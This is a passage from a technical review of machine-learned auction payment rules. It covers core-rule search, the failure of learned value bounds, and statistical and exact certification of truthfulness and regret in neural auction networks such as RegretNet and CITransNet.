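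### Searching for a better core rule

An auctioneer can also use computation before the auction to decide which core rule to adopt. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* describes each candidate rule by a reference point, a set of weights and an amplification. The rule picks the minimum-revenue core payments closest to the reference point, using the weights to measure distance. The amplification makes differences between the weights larger or smaller.

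In the running example, VCG-nearest splits the missing 3 equally, charging L1 4.5 and L2 5.5. If squared distance counted twice as much for L2 as for L1, L1 would cover 2 of the missing 3 and L2 would cover 1, so each would pay 5 in total. Amplifying the weights to four to one would change the payments to 5.4 for L1 and 4.6 for L2. Each pair of payments totals 10 and is in the core.

The search covered 366 rules. The designers could not compare them by assuming honest bids, because bidders shade their bids differently under each rule. Instead, they used a numerical solver to find approximate equilibria, which are bidding strategies from which no bidder could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. They computed 10,614 equilibria, one for each rule in each of 29 versions of an auction with two local bidders and one global bidder. The versions varied in the distribution of values and the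 correlation between bidders.

On average over the 29 versions, 20 rules beat VCG-nearest on efficiency, incentives and revenue. Seven of them did so in every version. The designers then tested seven of the best rules in a larger auction with four local and two global bidders, where they also performed well. The paper describes the possible gains over VCG-nearest as large and recommends two of the rules for practical use.

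The best rules gave better incentives to bidders with high values. Lubin and Parkes found the reverse in exchanges, where the Small rule worked best, so a good rule for one kind of market may not suit another. No single reference point or set of weights was best, because the results depended on how the parameters interacted.

Regulators in Australia and Canada have already used versions of VCG-nearest with weights based on reserve prices, which bidders cannot manipulate, although nobody had analysed those versions theoretically. The paper also cites laboratory experiments by Marszalec in which three core rules were more efficient than VCG, even when bidders did not follow the predicted equilibrium.

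If the search assumes the wrong distribution of values, the chosen rule may perform worse than expected. Its payments will still be individually rational and in the core for every set of bids, because the auctioneer computes them under those constraints.

### When a learned lower bound is wrong

Weakest-type payments rely on a lower limit for each bidder's values, which an auctioneer could learn from past auctions. In the running example, limits of 5 for L1 and L2 give core payments of 5 each.

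Now suppose L1 values A at 4. It still wins with an honest bid, because 4 + 7 is more than G's 10, but it pays 5 and ends up 1 worse off. The payments are no longer individually rational or truthful, since L1 would do better to bid below 3 and lose the auction.

The overcharge is never larger than the error in the model's estimate. Suppose the set $\Theta_i$ of values the auctioneer considers possible includes one that overstates bidder *i*'s true value for every bundle by at most $\delta$. Replacing the true values with this overestimate raises the best total by at most $\delta$, so

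$$p_i^{WT} - v_i(S_i^*) = \min_{\tilde v_i \in \Theta_i} w(\tilde v_i, v_{-i}) - w(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\le\; \delta$$

A small error rate per winner can still affect many auctions. If each of ten winners independently has a 5% chance of valuing its item below its learned limit, at least one will overpay in about 40% of auctions.

L1's bid of 4 contradicts the auctioneer's belief, so the auctioneer can detect the problem, but each way of fixing it has a cost:

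- **Cap the payment at the bid.** L1 pays 4. But as with a capped classifier price, a winner could then gain by bidding just above 3.
- **Drop the limit when a bid contradicts it.** The auctioneer could return to L1's VCG payment as its lower limit and then find core payments. But if L1 valued A at 6, it could bid 4.9 to escape the limit and would pay about 4.
- **Treat the limit as a reserve price.** The auctioneer ignores any bid from L1 below 5. No bidder in this example can then gain by misreporting, but when L1 values A at 4, G wins the pair and pays 7. The value of the allocation is 10 instead of 11, and the outcome is not in the core of the original bids.
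- **Leave a safety margin.** If the auctioneer lowers both limits from 5 to 4, L1 pays 4 and does not lose. But when L1 values A at 6, the payments total only 8, which is 2 short of the core.

A safety margin is the only one of these that keeps the auction efficient, truthful and individually rational, and it works only if the error cannot exceed the margin. Prasad and colleagues proved that an auction with these three properties cannot charge more than the weakest-type payments. For example, if L1 might value A at only 4, it can pay at most 4 when the other bids are 7 and 10. A margin large enough to cover every possible error lowers the payments to VCG payments.

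A learned model usually comes with an estimate of its typical error but no limit on its largest error. Its bounds are therefore safer when they are based on something certain, such as a minimum price the bidder has already agreed to pay.

### What each design leaves to the model

| What the model does | What holds for every set of bids | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the questions | Individual rationality and no deficit, plus core payments for the reported bundles under a core rule | Efficiency, revenue, incentives, and whether important losing bids are missing |
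| Helps choose a core rule in advance | Individual rationality, no deficit and core payments | Revenue, efficiency and incentives in equilibrium |
| Estimates the lowest possible values | No deficit | Individual rationality, truthfulness and whether the payments are in the core |

An auctioneer could combine the first two designs by using MLCA's questions and then applying a core rule found by the search. The payments would remain individually rational and in the core with respect to the reported values. The search results might not hold in MLCA, however, because bids there also affect later questions, whereas the solver was run on auctions in which bids affect only the outcome.

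## How can one check whether a learned payment rule keeps the constraints?

When a trained network, rather than a classical formula, sets the payments, one must check every constraint that the network's design does not guarantee. The difficulty depends on the constraint and on whether the check covers one auction or every possible set of bids.

### Checking one auction

Take again the network that charges L1 4.4 and L2 5.4 in the running example.

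| Requirement | What the checker computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | One comparison per bidder | Holds, since 4.4 is below 6 and 5.4 is below 7 |
| Weak budget balance | One sum | Holds, since the total is 9.8 |
| Core | One winner determination problem | Fails, since G would pay 10 |
| Truthfulness | The outcome of every possible misreport | Unknown from these payments alone |

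The core check is the search for the most violated coalition that constraint generation uses, and it also catches inefficient allocations.

The first three checks need only the bids and the outcome, so a regulator could run them on the records of a past auction. Truthfulness depends on what L1 would have paid after a different bid, so the checker needs the rule itself and has to run it many times. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an exact search takes about $n\,Q^m$ runs if each of *n* bidders bids on *m* items separately and each bid can take *Q* values. With 1,000 possible values, that is a million runs per bidder for two items and 10^30 for ten. If bidders bid on bundles, the exponent becomes the number of bundles, which is 1,023 for ten items.

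### From one auction to all auctions

A designer usually tests a network on simulated auctions. If violations occur with probability *q*, the chance that *N* independent tests find none is $(1-q)^N$, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*N*. If 10,000 tests find no violation, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.03%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests. Testing the core constraint also requires solving a winner determination problem for each auction.

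The bound covers only bids from the tested distribution. If L1's simulated values never exceeded 10, the tests don't show whether the rule keeps the constraints for a bid of 15. They also provide little information about how large a rare violation could be. A network that charged L1 600 for A in one auction out of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests.

Testing several networks and choosing one that passes weakens the result further. Suppose a designer trains 20 networks, each with a violation rate of 0.03%, and tests each one on 10,000 new auctions. Each network has a 5% chance of passing with no violations, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The designer needs to test the chosen network again on new auctions, or set a stricter standard that accounts for all 20 tests.

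Statistical bounds also exist for regret, the most a bidder can expect to gain by misreporting. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) studies auctions in which software bids on people's behalf, and applies an earlier result on how many samples are enough to estimate regret. The number of samples needed grows with the complexity of the rule and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

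This calculation assumes that the checker finds the best misreport in every sampled auction. If the search misses it, more samples only give a more precise average of numbers that are too low. Dube therefore recommends fixing the search before applying the statistical bound.

### Misreports that a gradient search misses

RegretNet's gradient search improves a misreport in small steps and can miss the best one. In the running example with VCG-nearest payments, L1 saves half of whatever it cuts from its bid, and its best misreport is just above 3, which gains it 1.5.

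A search that starts below 3 never moves, because L1 loses there and a small change in its bid makes no difference. A search that starts at 5.5 and moves in steps of 1 goes to 4.5, then 3.5, then 2.5, where L1 loses the item. Steps of 0.001 avoid overshooting in this way, but 300 of them lower the bid only from 6 to 5.7, where the gain is 0.15. A trained network smooths the jump at 3, but it may still have nearly flat regions, and the search can still overshoot.

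A study by You and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. It took four published designs, kept their original training settings, and searched again for misreports in 10,000 test auctions. Three of the designs are later relatives of RegretNet, and one of these, CITransNet, also takes public information about the bidders and items as input. The table shows results for three bidders and ten items, with regret in thousandths. Each item is worth between 0 and 1, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values.

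| Network | Starting points | Steps from each | Step-size setting | Regret, original search | Regret, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5.17 | 365.80 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 4.82 |

RegretNet's figure holds up, but RegretFormer's regret is about 70 times as high as the original search suggested. RegretFormer had also earned the most revenue of the first three, 6.18 compared with about 5.5 for the other two. That lead means little if bidders can gain so much by misreporting. (CITransNet's values came from a different distribution, so its figures are not comparable with the others.)

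The new search first tries 1,000 values for one item's bid at a time, keeping the other bids truthful. It then runs gradient searches from the best misreport for each item and from all of those misreports combined. For RegretFormer, it adds 240 random starting points. In an auction with two bidders and two items, which is small enough to search exhaustively, it found an average regret of 0.00071 in ALGnet, compared with the true value of 0.00072. The exhaustive search took 25.5 hours, and the new one took about a minute and a half.

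The first stage also gives a test of any reported regret, because a bidder's regret is at least as large as its best gain from changing a single bid. For ALGnet with ten items, that gain averaged 2.17 thousandths, so the originally reported regret of 1.56 thousandths must be too low.

No single choice of search settings worked best for every network. ALGnet's settings found a regret of 0.144 in RegretFormer, far more than RegretNet's more compute-intensive search did, but only a quarter of RegretNet's own regret. Every such search gives only a lower bound on regret, so even the 0.366 in the table may not be the maximum. An and Du similarly warn in their review that a network can look truthful under one search method and fail under a stronger one.

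The experiments covered only bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If bundle values can be arbitrary, even changing one bid at a time requires going through 2^*m* − 1 bundles for *m* items.

### Proving that no misreport gains more

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the gradient search with an exact one in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). Many networks are built from units that output the larger of their input and zero. An integer program can represent each unit with a yes-or-no variable that records which of the two it outputs. Solving the program can then find the report that gives a bidder the highest utility and prove that no other report does better.

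"Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks" modifies RegretNet so that an integer program can check it for strategyproofness. It replaces softmax with a similar function that the program can represent exactly. The payment formula is a bigger obstacle, because it multiplies a fraction by the value of the allocation, and both depend on the bidder's report. The paper either keeps the formula and solves a harder program, or lets the network output any payment and penalizes charges above the bid.

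The second option gives up the built-in guarantee of individual rationality to make truthfulness easier to check. For one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 7.2 seconds to 0.03 seconds, but the network overcharged the bidder in 5.5% of cases, by up to 0.0053. Cancelling those sales reduced revenue by about 1%.

Each certificate covers every misreport by one bidder, but for only one set of true values. Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 cases for most networks and 250 for the larger auctions, which had at most three bidders and three items. With two bidders and three items, each case took 161 seconds on average. The certificates remove the error in the search, but a designer still needs statistics to draw conclusions about values between the tested ones.

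They also confirm that gradient search underestimates regret. In the smaller auctions, the average regret it found was between 53% and 84% of the certified average. With two bidders and two items, certified regret averaged between 0.011 and 0.017, but in a few cases it was about 0.1.

Checking all true values at once is harder. Dube proves that deciding whether a compactly described mechanism is exactly truthful is coNP-hard, so no efficient method works for every mechanism unless P = NP. It may still be possible to check small networks or simple auctions.

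*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) shows how to check a learned auction of a single item. A deterministic single-item auction can be truthful exactly when a winner that raises its bid still wins. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won, so it never pays more than it bid. Guo and colleagues therefore train only the allocation rule and use $n^2$ integer programs, where *n* is the number of bidders, to search all possible bids for a winner that would lose by bidding more. If the programs find none, the auction is exactly truthful for every set of bids.

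If the check finds violations, the designer can train the network again, penalize the cases found, or repair the outcome. The repair raises a winner's price to the bid above which that bidder always wins, and withholds the item if the winner bid less than that. Repeated training was usually enough in auctions with two to five bidders whose values were correlated. Average revenue was within 1% of an upper bound in the main tests with two, three and five bidders.

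These networks had only two layers of 20 units. Guo and colleagues also applied their check to a version of RegretNet with two layers of 50, which took between 21 and 100 minutes with five bidders. All the networks passed, but the larger RegretNet earned slightly less than the better of two simple classical auctions on all ten five-bidder distributions. It may have needed more training, since it was trained for the same number of steps as the smaller network.

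The single-item test does not extend directly to bundles. An and Du note that when a bidder has values for several bundles, suitable prices exist only if the allocation rule satisfies cyclic monotonicity, which compares whole loops of reports. The greedy rule that sold a bidder item 1 in one case and all four items in another violates this condition with a loop of only two reports. GemNet does not need this check because its menus guarantee truthfulness by design.

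Individual rationality and budget balance should be easier to certify for all bids, because checking them doesn't require comparing a bidder's report with an alternative report. An integer program could search for bids at which a winner pays more than it bid or the payments add up to less than zero.

A certificate applies only to the network it was computed for. If retraining changes a bidder's utility by at most η at every set of bids, the bidder's regret can rise by at most 2η, because the utility from the best misreport can rise by up to η and the utility from bidding truthfully can fall by up to η. Dube uses a bound of this kind to decide when a bidding program has changed enough to need a new check.

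### Looking inside the network

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, examined how a trained CITransNet represents an auction internally. Their main network auctions five items to two bidders, and one of its layers holds 64 numbers for each bidder-item pair. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these numbers as a combination of at most 32 of 512 "features". Replacing the original numbers with the rewritten ones changed total payments by only 0.0005 on average, so the features capture nearly everything the payments depend on.

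They then multiplied one feature at a time by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and measured the effect on outcomes such as revenue, bidders' utility and the share of its value that a bidder pays. For 165 features, the outcome they had chosen in advance moved steadily in the predicted direction. More than half of these features affected the payment share.

Kong and colleagues searched for misreports again after each of these changes and found that some also affected incentives. Strengthening a feature significantly increased the regret they found for 26 of the 165 features and reduced it for 17. Doubling one feature that lets a bidder keep more of its value raised average regret by 0.033, which is large for a network trained to keep regret near zero.

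An experiment like this can show that a feature influences payments in the tested auctions, and it might suggest where to adjust a network, but it cannot show that the network keeps a constraint for all bids. Its regret figures come from a light gradient search, with three rounds of 20 starting points and 200 small steps from each. You et al. found that a similar search with 100 starting points had missed more than 80% of CITransNet's regret in an auction of the same size. A feature that appears to reduce regret might therefore only make profitable misreports harder to find.

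Simple checks on the outcome can also reveal problems, without any explanation of the network's internals. In one auction that Kong and colleagues examined, the network sold almost nothing and created a value of about 0.0002, which they trace to features associated with low revenue and little trade. One can calculate from the bids alone that giving each item to the bidder who valued it most would have created about 1.58. The outcome was therefore far outside the core, as can happen when a network is trained for revenue.

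Giving outside auditors access to a network can also reveal the bids. Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) show in *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* that anyone with the network's weights and the published allocation and payments can search for the bids that produced them. With two bidders and two items, they recovered 93% of bids to within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 4% by guessing. With two bidders and three items, they recovered only 26%, but a participant who knew its own bids could recover 91% of its rival's. Adding noise to the allocation cut the recovery rate in the two-item auction to about 10% and reduced revenue by about 0.5%. An auctioneer could instead give the weights only to an auditor sworn to secrecy, but the bidders would then have to trust the auditor's report.
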